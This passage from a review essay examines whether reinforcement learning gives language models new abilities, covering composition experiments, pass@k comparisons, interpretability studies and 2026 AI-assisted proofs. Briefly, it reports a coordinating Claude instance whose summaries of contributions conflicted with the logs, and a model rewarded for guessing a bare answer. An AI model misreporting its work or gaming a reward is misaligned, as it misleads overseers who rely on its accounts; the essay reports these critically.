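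The variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising strings. Supervised training had included no examples of the simplifications below. In the table, X and Y can stand for any part of a circuit, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and ¬ means "not".

| Simplification | Required during GRPO | Correct uses on test circuits |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
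| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

In each of the first three, the part in brackets has a constant value, so the model had learned something more general than the cases it was trained on. It never solved the fourth, which works on a different principle. This is good evidence of transfer, but only to a closely related problem. It is weaker evidence of novelty than the grammar experiment, because Qwen3-4B's pretraining data almost certainly covered Boolean algebra, and renaming the gates doesn't disguise the underlying ideas.

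### Practising the combination

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 functions that transform strings of letters. One removes repeated neighbouring letters, and another adds the reversed string to the end. Applied in that order, they turn "book" into "bok" and then "bokkob". The researchers trained the model on each function separately by rejection fine-tuning and identified the functions only by meaningless names, such as func_16.

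Yuan and colleagues then continued training in different ways, using some of the functions, and tested the model on combinations of the others.

| Further training | Accuracy with two functions | Accuracy with three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on single functions raised the model's accuracy on them to about 90%. If a three-function problem required only three correct applications, the model should have solved about 73% of such problems. It solved almost none, so compounding errors can't be the main cause. In more than half of its failures, it didn't combine the functions at all, for example by working out only one of them. After reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, this error disappeared, and the most common mistake was getting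 a single function wrong.

On hard problems with five nested functions, the advantage of a model trained on both single functions and pairs grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. On problems with one or two functions, the advantage shrank as the number of attempts rose, as Yue and colleagues found for released models on ordinary benchmarks. Yuan and colleagues conclude that new skills may not show up on such benchmarks because the base models already do well on them.

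But the model may already have had some of this skill. All the examples in the first stage of training had a single function, which may have taught the model to stop after one. Llama had surely seen nested functions in pretraining, and Abdulsalam and colleagues object that the experiment can't distinguish creating an ability to combine functions from amplifying an existing one. The comparison with rejection fine-tuning is also less controlled than theirs, since the two methods used different learning rates and batch sizes. However, *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which uses the same functions and adds ten ways of routing strings between them, also reports that RL after supervised training substantially improved composition at several depths.

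He, Li and colleagues also found that training on the parts was insufficient, in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to work with data structures such as lists and search trees, with one version trained on single operations, such as inserting 4 at position 2, and another on sequences of operations. Training on sequences improved both skills, but training on single operations did little for sequences. The difference was largest when the model had to carry out separate branches of a calculation and merge the results. On those tasks, every version was nearly perfect on single operations, but the score of the version trained only on single operations soon fell to almost zero on the whole task as the problems grew longer.

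He and colleagues also tried supervised training on worked solutions that a program had generated from templates. The resulting models did well on problems of the lengths they had practised but much worse on longer ones, where reinforcement learning (RL) held up better. Copied errors can't explain the difference, because the solutions came from a program. Learning from failures is therefore probably not the only reason RL generalised better in these experiments, though none of the experiments isolates the other reasons.

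Composition can mean a longer chain of familiar steps or a new arrangement of the same number of steps. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separated the two with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target (4, 3, 2 and 2 make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4). They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on puzzles of three and four numbers. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, then solved 68% of five-number puzzles and 41% of six-number puzzles within 32 attempts.

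To test new arrangements, Park and colleagues removed every training puzzle built on the pattern A/B + C, along with its four-number extensions. The base model sometimes wrote such expressions, but very rarely for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget. After training on the remaining patterns, the smallest model learned to use the missing ones correctly. Such an exclusion is hard to make complete because a puzzle can have more than one solution. For example, the numbers 6, 3 and 4 make 6 as 6 × (4 − 3), but also as 6/3 + 4. Even so, the model mainly learned when to use a pattern, and a search for the pattern itself would miss this kind of novelty.

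Some arrangements remained difficult. To write A/(B − C/D), a model has to commit to the first division before it has worked out the divisor. The smallest model was correct 61% of the time when it used a division with one number on the left and three on the right, and 88% of the time when there were two on each side. Supervised training produced a different order of difficulty, so the task alone can't explain the pattern. Park and colleagues found a related pattern in Goedel-Prover-V2, a model that writes formal mathematical proofs. Proofs with most of the work in the second of two parts made up 35% of its supervised training data but only 29% of what it wrote for the same problems after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may therefore make awkward structures rarer while making other combinations available.

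Learning to combine skills on one task can also help a model on another. Yuan and colleagues tested their string-trained models on Countdown without any reinforcement learning on that puzzle. Training on nested string functions raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35% in a model that had already learned the basics of Countdown. A model without those basics failed completely.

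### How much pretraining has to supply

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) measured what a model must have learned before RL can add to it. They trained models with 100 million parameters on ten billion tokens of computer-generated arithmetic problems about things like the number of animals in a zoo. The pretraining problems took two to ten operations. They counted a solution as correct only if every step and the answer were right.

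They then trained copies of the model with GRPO on problems of different lengths. On problems within the pretraining range, GRPO raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as one would expect from sharpening. On problems beyond that range, training on problems of 11 to 14 operations consistently raised pass@128. These training problems were just outside the pretraining range, and the base model could still solve some of them in 128 attempts. The gains extended to problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost always failed. Training on problems that were too easy or much too hard brought no such gains.

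This could explain why studies of RL disagree. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers who find only sharpening tested mathematics and programming problems that pretraining already covered well, while those who find new abilities used unfamiliar tasks. The explanation is plausible, but the result on problems within the pretraining range is partly a ceiling effect. The base model already solved nearly all the problems in that range within 128 attempts, so no training method could have raised pass@128 by much.

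In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how much of the pretraining data consisted of two-operation problems set in an unfamiliar context. During RL, half the problems came from this context and took up to 20 operations. The model didn't learn to solve the longer problems when the context had made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, but at 1% it learned to solve even those with 20 operations. Its solutions to longer problems also tended to differ in structure from those in the familiar context, so it wasn't just changing the nouns in an old solution.

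This experiment does not establish 1% as a general threshold. Here, 0.1% was about ten million tokens, and 1% of a commercial model's pretraining data would be a huge amount of text on one subject. A larger model may need a much smaller share, or the absolute number of examples may matter more than the share. The result does show that RL can fail because a model lacks very simple knowledge, since two-operation examples were enough to make the 20-operation problems learnable.

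Supervised training can supply this starting point. With the same total computation, models trained on worked examples of 11 to 14 operations and then with RL did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than models trained with RL alone. Rewarding correct intermediate steps also helped, raising pass@1 on problems of 15 to 20 operations by 4–5%. This fits the finding from the grammar that rewarding only the final answer doesn't prevent invalid steps.

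### Starting without any successes

Zhang and colleagues recommend training on problems that the model fails on one attempt but solves within many. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tried to train models without these occasional successes. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles based on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 browser game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. They created a programming language based on the game and wrote new puzzles for it. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept robots whose tape contains a certain sequence of colours, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

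Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in this family, with 128 attempts at each. GRPO with a reward of 1 for a fully correct program and 0 otherwise made no progress, because there were no successes to reinforce. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of test cases a program passed. The reward rose for about 100 steps and then stalled, when hardly any programs were fully correct. After they switched back to the 0/1 reward, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded for about 450 steps. Then the success rate jumped, and the final model solved the whole family.

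Each step used 768 attempts, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would have produced about 35 successes during the 450 flat steps. The partial credit only needed to make success frequent enough for the model to learn to solve the puzzles from the 0/1 reward.

The failed run with a 0/1 reward is also better evidence than the 0% at pass@128 that the puzzles were out of reach. Failing all 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles shows only that the model's average success rate was probably below about one in 4,000. At that rate, roughly one training step in six would have included a success, and the model might well have started to learn. It didn't, which suggests that the true rate was much lower.

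Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking, but the network trained on modular addition had already memorised every training example before it generalised. In this experiment, the model rarely solved even the training puzzles until the jump, so the long delay looks more like a wait for rare successes to accumulate.

Partial credit didn't always work. On a harder family of *Manufactoria* puzzles, the share of test cases passed rose slightly and then stalled, and the model never wrote a fully correct program. Training on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if they were of the right type. Training on puzzles about matching colour patterns prepared the model for the sequence puzzles, but training on equally difficult puzzles that treated the colours as binary numbers didn't.

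The programs were new to the model, and also to its training data because the notation was invented. The underlying idea is less new, since the puzzles resemble building a finite-state automaton, which computer science textbooks explain. Such an automaton is a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads symbols. Qwen may therefore have learned to express a known idea in an unfamiliar language, which is still a substantial achievement for a model that began with no measurable success.

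### When the familiar method stops working

In the *Manufactoria* experiment, training rewarded the model for solving the same type of puzzle that appeared in the test. The transformative problems in *OMEGA*, an earlier benchmark by Sun and colleagues, are harder in this respect, because training rewards one method and the test requires another. In one pair, the training problems ask for the roots of polynomials that a solver can find by testing a list of candidate fractions. The test includes

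$$x^5 + 10x^3 + 20x - 4 = 0$$

which has no such root. The trick is to substitute $x = t - 2/t$. Most of the terms cancel, leaving $t^5 - 32/t^5 = 4$, which is a quadratic equation in $t^5$ with the solutions 8 and −4.

After GRPO training on 1,000 problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did much better on the familiar problems, but its accuracy on the transformative ones stayed near zero in most cases. Training lowered its accuracy on the matrix-rank problems, the one setting where the base model had done unusually well. The trained model also rarely managed to combine two skills it had practised separately. Gains on harder versions of familiar problems could be large. Accuracy rose by 53 percentage points on logic puzzles more complex than those in training, but by only 8 on harder geometry problems.

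Yuan and colleagues attribute *OMEGA*'s weak results on composition to training that never rewarded composition. Their own experiment and He and colleagues' experiment support this. DELTA reports an exception in its other main task, writing programs that simulate bouncing balls. Sun and colleagues trained a model on six separate complications, such as gravity or a moving container, and its success on several unseen combinations rose from almost nothing to 60–70%. They suggest that programs are easier to combine because the model can merge pieces of code without inventing a new line of reasoning.

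The same model still scored near zero on DELTA's transformative problems, which included balls that follow perfectly repeating paths. This test is harder to interpret than the polynomial test. An accurate simulator should handle a repeating path like any other, so some of the failures may come from imprecise code rather than the lack of a new idea.

The transformative results are good evidence that models of this size don't spontaneously switch to a better method when a practised one fails. They are much weaker evidence that RL can't teach the better method, because no attempt using it earned a reward. A fairer test would train on the transformative problems themselves, with partial credit if necessary, and then check whether the model had learned the new method or solved the problems some other way.

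Nearly all the new behaviour in these experiments was therefore combinational in Boden's sense. The models shortened, nested or rearranged operations they had already learned, mostly when training rewarded the combination and at least a few attempts succeeded. Real problems seldom divide so neatly into parts, and few have a checker that can verify every step. The models were also small. The two experiments with fully known pretraining data used models of 100 million parameters or fewer, and the largest models trained in the other experiments had eight billion. A larger model has learned more operations to combine, which could make RL more productive, but it has also been trained on more combinations, which makes anything new harder to identify.

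## Comparisons of released language models before and after reinforcement learning

Researchers can often obtain versions of a released language model from before and after reinforcement learning (RL) and give both the same problems. These comparisons test whether RL produces behaviour that is new to the model. They reveal little about whether that behaviour was absent from the pretraining data or is new to people, because the pretraining texts are unavailable and the problems have known answers.

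### Where the curves cross

Yue and colleagues published the best-known comparison in 2025. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, each with a version trained with GRPO and rewarded only for correct answers. They also tested models on programming and on questions about images, though most of those models had been instruction-tuned before RL. On the mathematics benchmarks, each model made between 128 and 1,024 attempts at every problem.

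The RL-trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, one RL-trained model started nearly 30 points ahead but also fell behind. The programming and image tests showed the same pattern.

The curves cross because RL pushed success rates towards the extremes. After training, the models had more problems that they solved on almost every attempt, but also more that they never solved. On the 2024 AIME, the seven-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 questions at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a block of about 50 programming problems, a model solved 23 before RL and 20 after, including one that it had missed before.

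Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tested it at intervals, both on the 2,000 problems it was practising and on 821 others.

| GRPO steps | Practised problems, pass@1 | Practised problems, pass@256 | Other problems, pass@1 | Other problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
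| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model stopped finding solutions even to some problems it was trained on. But the decline was small at first, and it depended on the algorithm. Of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared, three matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the 821 other problems. The base model therefore often, but not always, has an advantage at large $k$.

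Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, explain the losses by noting that a model often fails every attempt at a hard problem in a batch, so only easier problems affect the update. Because the same parameters are used for all problems, that update can make correct answers to the hard ones even rarer. Before RL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 18 of their test problems between one and four times in 256 attempts. After RL, three of these problems had no successes, 11 still had between one and four, and four had more. Some of these losses may be due to chance, since a model with a true success rate of one in 256 on a problem has a 37% chance of failing all 256 attempts in a second test.

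### Lucky guesses and probable answers

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues removed the questions that a model could sometimes answer without working through them, which left 18 of the 30. They then read every solution with a correct final answer to the hardest remaining questions, those with success rates below 5%. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of six questions, excluding one unclear case, and the RL-trained model had at least one for four of six. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the figures were 24 of 25 and 23 of 25. These small samples suggest that most of the base model's rare successes came from sound reasoning. The programming results, which luck affects less, support this.

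Yue and colleagues then asked whether the base model could have written the RL-trained model's solutions. They measured this by perplexity, which for an answer of $T$ tokens is

$$\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Bigr)$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. A low value means that the base model gives each token a high probability on average. The RL-trained model's answers had perplexities similar to the lowest among the base model's own answers. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model was very likely to generate such answers.

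An answer's low perplexity under the base model doesn't mean that the model is likely to produce it. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely single sequence in 1,000 flips is heads every time. Its perplexity is 1.11, compared with about 1.38 for a typical sequence, but the chance of getting it is about one in $10^{46}$. Similarly, the base model can almost never produce a particular answer even if every token in it is probable, because sampling usually includes some less probable choices. The test also used only two AIME problems. It is reasonable evidence that RL-trained models build their answers from familiar pieces, but weak evidence that the base model would put the pieces together in the same way.

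### What distillation adds

Distillation gave a different result from reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues tested a seven-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. It solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested, so supervised training had taught it solutions from the training data that were new to it.

Kim and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a teacher's knowledge from that of its reasoning style. They fine-tuned a small model only on a teacher's solutions to problems that the small model had already solved at least once in 256 attempts. Its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark rose from 60% to 68%, but its pass@$k$ at large $k$ did not improve. Training a model of the same size on 800,000 DeepSeek-R1 responses raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 56.7% to 70.0%. Kim and colleagues conclude that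 distillation expands the range of problems a model can solve only when it supplies new knowledge. However, their model learned from fewer than 30,000 solutions, so the amount of training could also explain the difference.

Another experiment by Kim and colleagues counts against the simplest version of the sharpening account. Rejection fine-tuning, which trains the base model on its own correct answers, raised test accuracy only from 62.6% to 63.4%. Training the base model on correct answers from the RL-trained model instead raised it to 74.2%, close to the RL-trained model's 74.8%. RL had therefore changed the correct answers themselves as well as how often they appeared. Kim and colleagues infer that the base model's output contained no answers of this quality, but such answers may only have been rare, since the fine-tuning used at most eight correct answers per problem.

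### Borrowing a few choices

Newer models can show the same crossing. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of RL training, reports that RL raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. On a 30-question test, that drop would amount to one question.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they had trained by GRPO to examine where the gain in pass@1 comes from. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, RL raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

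If RL only concentrated probability on the answers to which the base model already gave the highest probability, the same gain should be possible without training. Power sampling attempts this by drawing whole answers in proportion to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^4$, so that an answer twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. On MATH500, it raised the base model's accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while RL reached 84.4%. On the AIME problems, it brought no consistent gain. It beat ordinary sampling on the 2025 questions, 13.8% to 9.6%, but taking the most likely token at every step gave 13.3%.

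The power sampling procedure is approximate and worked poorly on long answers, with the share of AIME attempts that gave no final answer rising from 12.2% to 22.4%. Even so, the result is fairly good evidence that RL does more than favour the base model's most probable answers. It doesn't rule out sharpening, because the most probable answers need not be correct, and RL uses a checker to identify the correct ones.

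Zhang and colleagues next built a hybrid of the two models, which writes each token as follows:

1. Both models read the problem and the answer so far, and each identifies its most likely next token.
2. If they agree on that token, the base model samples the next token in the usual way.
3. If they disagree, the hybrid uses the RL-trained model's choice.

The hybrid took only about 4% of its tokens from the RL-trained model, but it reached a pass@1 of 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from RL. Every hybrid answer began with "Alright", the RL-trained model's usual first word. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright" was enough on its own to recover 35% of the gain. The later borrowed tokens raised pass@1 by another 5.2 percentage points. When Zhang and colleagues instead used the base model's most likely token at the points of disagreement, pass@1 rose only 1.5 points above the level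 reached with the opening word alone, so most of the later benefit depended on the RL-trained model's particular tokens.

Few of these choices look like reasoning techniques. In a sample of successful answers, about three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.6% were openings or signs of reflection such as "Wait". Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered the base model's accuracy to 4.5%. The RL-trained model seems to have learned when a pause helps, which a fixed rule can't reproduce.

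With more attempts, the hybrid did better than the model from which it borrowed.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | RL-trained model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The hybrid's lead over the RL-trained model at 256 attempts is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. Choosing one model or the other at random for each whole answer gave only 61.5%, so the benefit came from combining them within an answer. The hybrid runs both models for every token, so each attempt takes more computation. The RL-trained model had evidently learned useful choices, but its own pass@256 didn't reflect them because its answers had also become less varied.

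The small number of borrowed tokens doesn't show whether the answers were new to the model, because a few tokens can determine whether an answer succeeds, and the base model might almost never choose them. An average hybrid answer contained about 250 borrowed tokens. Suppose that success depends on ten of them. If the base model would have made each of those ten choices 60% of the time, it would make all ten about once in 165 attempts, and RL has only sharpened its behaviour. At 20% each, it would need about ten million attempts, and the complete answer is new in practice.

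The base model solved 61.6% of the problems within 256 attempts, so most of the hybrid's successes were on problems the base model could already solve. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish that RL creates lines of reasoning unavailable to the base model.

### Features inside the models

Researchers have also looked for new features inside models after RL. Two studies used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into interpretable features, and reached opposite conclusions.

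Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained one autoencoder on a small Qwen model's activity before and throughout RL to follow the same features over time. Most of the change was in about ten features. The ones that became stronger mainly concerned arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and mathematical formatting. Strengthening these features in the original model, without any RL, raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly more than the 17.5% after RL.

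Much of this gain came from better formatting. In one example, the original model worked out the right answer but left off the tags that the checker required. When Du and colleagues scored answers regardless of format, RL had raised accuracy only from 27.5% to 30.8%. A further 2,000 training steps raised accuracy on this measure from about 30% to 40.8%, so longer training improved more than formatting.

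They also took 29 GSM8K problems that a related base model got wrong when it always chose its most likely token, but got right after RL. The base model solved each of the 29 at least once in 64 attempts. This is clear evidence of sharpening, but the test was easy to pass because the base model's average success rate on these problems was already 23.5% per attempt.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 features that emerge during training. It scores each feature by how much more strongly the feature responds to words associated with reasoning than to other words. The 13 scores were near zero at the first RL checkpoints and clearly positive by the end. One feature responds to the phrase "The final answer is", another to "we can write", and another to the beginnings of structured solutions. The paper concludes that RL built reasoning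 behaviours that the base model didn't have.

That conclusion is too strong. The comparison starts from early RL checkpoints rather than the base model, and the autoencoder learned its features from the fully trained model, so it is more likely to find features that model uses. A model pretrained on mathematics had almost certainly written "we can write" before RL. The features may show that the model came to rely on these phrases more, or to use them for a different purpose, but they aren't a new method of solving problems. The two studies also disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since both found that RL strengthened ways of laying out an answer.

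A model can gain new features without gaining much ability. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts produced 35 features that didn't emerge with easier problems, far more than any other group of problems produced. But it raised average accuracy on five benchmarks only from 30.9% to 31.9%, while training on problems that the model had solved at least once in eight attempts raised it to 38.1%.

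### Gains at large k

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report that a different training recipe can raise pass@256. Each of its three rounds has the same steps:

1. The model makes up to 256 attempts at each training problem, which sorts the problems by difficulty.
2. A stronger model writes solutions to 20 problems, ten that the model can barely solve and ten just beyond its reach.
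3. The model learns from these solutions by supervised training.
4. GRPO continues on problems chosen to be hard while still producing some successes.

A recipe that combines RL with some distillation from a teacher raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points across five models and three benchmarks, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. This fits the controlled experiments in the previous section, in which RL added most when the training problems were just outside the model's range. But the main comparison has no version trained on the teacher's solutions alone, so we can't tell from this gain what RL would have achieved without a teacher.

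Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. Cai and colleagues give Qwen3-8B a pass@1 of 0% on both the 2024 and 2025 AIME, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured about 20% on each for the base version of that model. Unfinished or badly formatted answers could explain the difference. If so, some of the improvement may come from giving answers that the checker can read. Ordinary RLVR also raised this model's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly higher than the 33.3% reached with the curriculum.

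An average can also hide gains from ordinary RLVR. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some became solvable during training while others stopped being so. The losses increasingly offset the gains as training continued. When the researchers restricted updates to problems with no successes in eight rollouts, pass@256 rose above the base model's. Updates from problems with more successes could lower pass@256.

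*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) claims that ordinary RLVR can only exploit, preserve or lose what the base model already contains. These results count against that claim if "contains" means solvable within 256 attempts, but not if it means having any probability above zero.

### How well pass@k tests for novelty

As in some of the controlled experiments, new abilities may not show up in scores that were already near the maximum before reinforcement learning. In the experiment with six algorithms, Qwen2.5-7B already solved 96.2% of MATH500 within 256 attempts, so no method could have added more than 3.8 points. The AIME leaves more room for improvement, but a single question changes a year's score by 3.3 points.

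Guessing probably favours the base model at large $k$. Zhang and colleagues counted an average of 9.4 different final answers per 16 attempts from the base model and 8.0 from the RL-trained one. A model that gives more different answers is more likely to hit the right number by luck. The hand checks suggest that this advantage is small on the problems examined, but nobody can read every solution in a large test.

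Lucky guesses can also affect training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* describes a geometry problem on which the model earned a reward for writing only the number 40. RL on that one problem made the model guess more often and solve fewer problems by reasoning. Its average answer shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 65.0% to 48.4%.

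The conclusion can also depend on the number of attempts. At 128 attempts, Zhang and colleagues' RL-trained model was still 4.6 points ahead of its base model, and anyone who stopped there would have concluded that RL had extended what the model could do. At 256 attempts, the two were level. Temperature mattered less in these experiments. Yue and colleagues raised the RL-trained model's temperature until its outputs were about as varied as the base model's, which helped slightly but didn't close the gap. Outputs can evidently vary in wording without including a variety of useful approaches.

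Contamination, where test problems appear in the training data, can make a base model look more capable than it is. Zhang and colleagues removed duplicates of the 2022 and 2023 AIME problems from their RL training set, but they couldn't do the same for the text Qwen was trained on. If that text included a published solution, the base model may reproduce it once in several hundred attempts. Under pass@k, the problem then counts as one the base model could already solve, even if RL later taught the model to work it out.

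Pass@k also doesn't distinguish between methods of solving a problem. If a model replaces a clumsy solution with an elegant one, its score doesn't rise, because it could already solve the problem. It may solve many more problems just by making fewer arithmetic mistakes, without any new idea. A rise or fall in pass@k therefore doesn't show whether the model has learned new strategies.

How far these results extend depends on the training conditions. In a blog post, Setlur and Kumar of Carnegie Mellon University argue that RL mainly sharpens what the base model already does when the answers are short, the training problems are narrow and the reward is only 0 or 1. In their own work, training with a process reward let a model solve many problems that an earlier version had failed to solve in 256 attempts. They also expect RL to produce new strategies when a model is better at checking answers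 than at producing them. RL can then reward the model for chaining attempts, checks and revisions, which may produce a long solution that the base model would almost never write.

The public experiments are also small. Yue and colleagues' 450 training steps used about 460,000 rollouts, while the larger version of AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games. Leading laboratories use far more RL than the public experiments do, on much larger models. But more training with the same method might not help, since pass@256 fell steadily over those 450 steps.

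*Ring-Zero* (2026) offers some evidence from a trillion-parameter model. The share of problems the model solved within 1,024 attempts rose early in RL and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. The paper attributes the early rise to dormant reasoning patterns from pretraining. Some of the rise may instead come from changes in formatting. In Du and colleagues' much smaller model, about 86% of the strengthening of features occurred in the first 50 steps, and most of that early strengthening involved formatting.

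## Reported discoveries and unintended behaviour of deployed systems

In 2026, language models from the leading laboratories proved theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades, so AI systems can reach results that are new to people. The reports seldom show which part of training was responsible, because the developers combine pretraining, RL, long searches while the model is in use, and automatic proof checking. The reports don't compare the full system with versions that lack one of these components. But some of them record who proposed what, and specialists can often recognise which parts of a proof are old.

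### What the model contributed

A minimum spanning tree connects every point in a network using the set of links with the lowest total weight. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) gave the first method that finds one in time proportional to the size of the network without making random choices. A linear-time method that makes random choices already existed. The best previous method without random choices was slower only by a factor that stays below five for any network that could physically exist, but whether that factor could be removed had been an open problem for decades.

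The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes three researchers' statement that the main ideas in their work were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers then verified, simplified and clarified the work. Their statement is unusually clear about the source of the ideas, but it doesn't explain how the model produced them. The model may have learned a general skill from RL on other proofs, recombined published algorithms, or tried many approaches before one worked. The researchers ran it at settings called Ultra and Max effort, which suggests that a long search at runtime helped.

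In other papers, the credit is split more evenly between people and the model. *Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026) is about finding the split of a network into two parts that has the least weight crossing it, when an algorithm can learn about the network only through queries that return the weight crossing a given split. GPT-6 Astra came up with the argument behind the paper's best bound on the number of queries needed to certify the answer. The paper's algorithm is based on a method that Paweł Gawrychowski had published with two colleagues. He mentioned in conversation that the method also worked in this setting, and the model quickly wrote up the proof.

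For *A Low-Diameter Nash-Williams--Tutte Theorem* (2026), the researchers had shown that a network contains nearly $k$ trees with certain useful properties. After extensive exploration, GPT-6 Astra suggested that all $k$ were possible and proposed an approach. The researchers then developed a proof with a substantially different structure, so the model's lasting contribution was the stronger theorem statement.

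### A search with its failures on record

A result about the Riemann zeta function is much more fully documented. The function's zeros encode how the prime numbers are distributed, and the Riemann hypothesis of 1859 is that all the zeros relevant to this distribution lie on a single vertical line. By 2026, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an unreleased research version of Claude raised this proven minimum to 67.2%.

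Claude first tried 650 ideas, and all of them failed. In a second session, one instance of the model coordinated about 60 others. Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, which Claude wrote from the logs, reports that two of them produced the core ideas, 30 made attempts that failed or went unused, and 13 checked other agents' work. The coordinator's later summaries of who had contributed what conflicted with the logs in two places, so a model's recollection of a discovery isn't a reliable guide to where the discovery came from.

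The first core idea gave a bound of one half, and its last step is simple counting. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs. Claude used a matrix, computable from the primes, in which each distinct zero on the line can account for one positive eigenvalue (a number describing how the matrix acts in one direction). Each pair off the line can also account for only one, although it contains two zeros. If a range contains $N$ zeros, of which $N_0$ are distinct and on the line, the number of positive eigenvalues $n_+$ therefore satisfies, leaving out small corrections,

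$$n_+ \le N_0 + \frac{N-N_0}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N_0 \ge 2n_+ - N$$

The primes show that $n_+$ is at least about three-quarters of $N$. In a range with 100 zeros, that means 75 positive eigenvalues. If only 40 zeros were on the line, the other 60 would form 30 pairs, and there could be at most 70 positive eigenvalues. At least 50 zeros must therefore be on the line.

This idea came from a failed plan. One agent had reported, as an obstacle, that a related operator had dozens of negative eigenvalues. The coordinator did nothing with this for 12 hours, then asked another agent to use negative eigenvalues to limit the number of zeros off the line. That agent found that the correct matrix had no negative eigenvalues in the ranges it tested, so it counted the positive ones instead.

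A different agent raised the bound to two-thirds with a new inequality, after the coordinator had recommended another method. The agent took more than three hours to find the inequality, which has a five-line proof. Another agent, given only the statement, proved it in under two minutes.

Most of the ingredients were already published, including a recent theorem about pairs of zeros, a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri and an inequality of John von Neumann's. The agent that found the first bound had no internet access and named the researchers behind the theorem from memory, so some of the material evidently came from pretraining. In Boden's terms the discovery was mainly combinational. The search also had all three of Sutton's steps, since the agents proposed ideas, checked them and passed on what survived. But the model could already do advanced mathematics when the record begins, so whether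 that ability came from pretraining or RL can't be determined from the record.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

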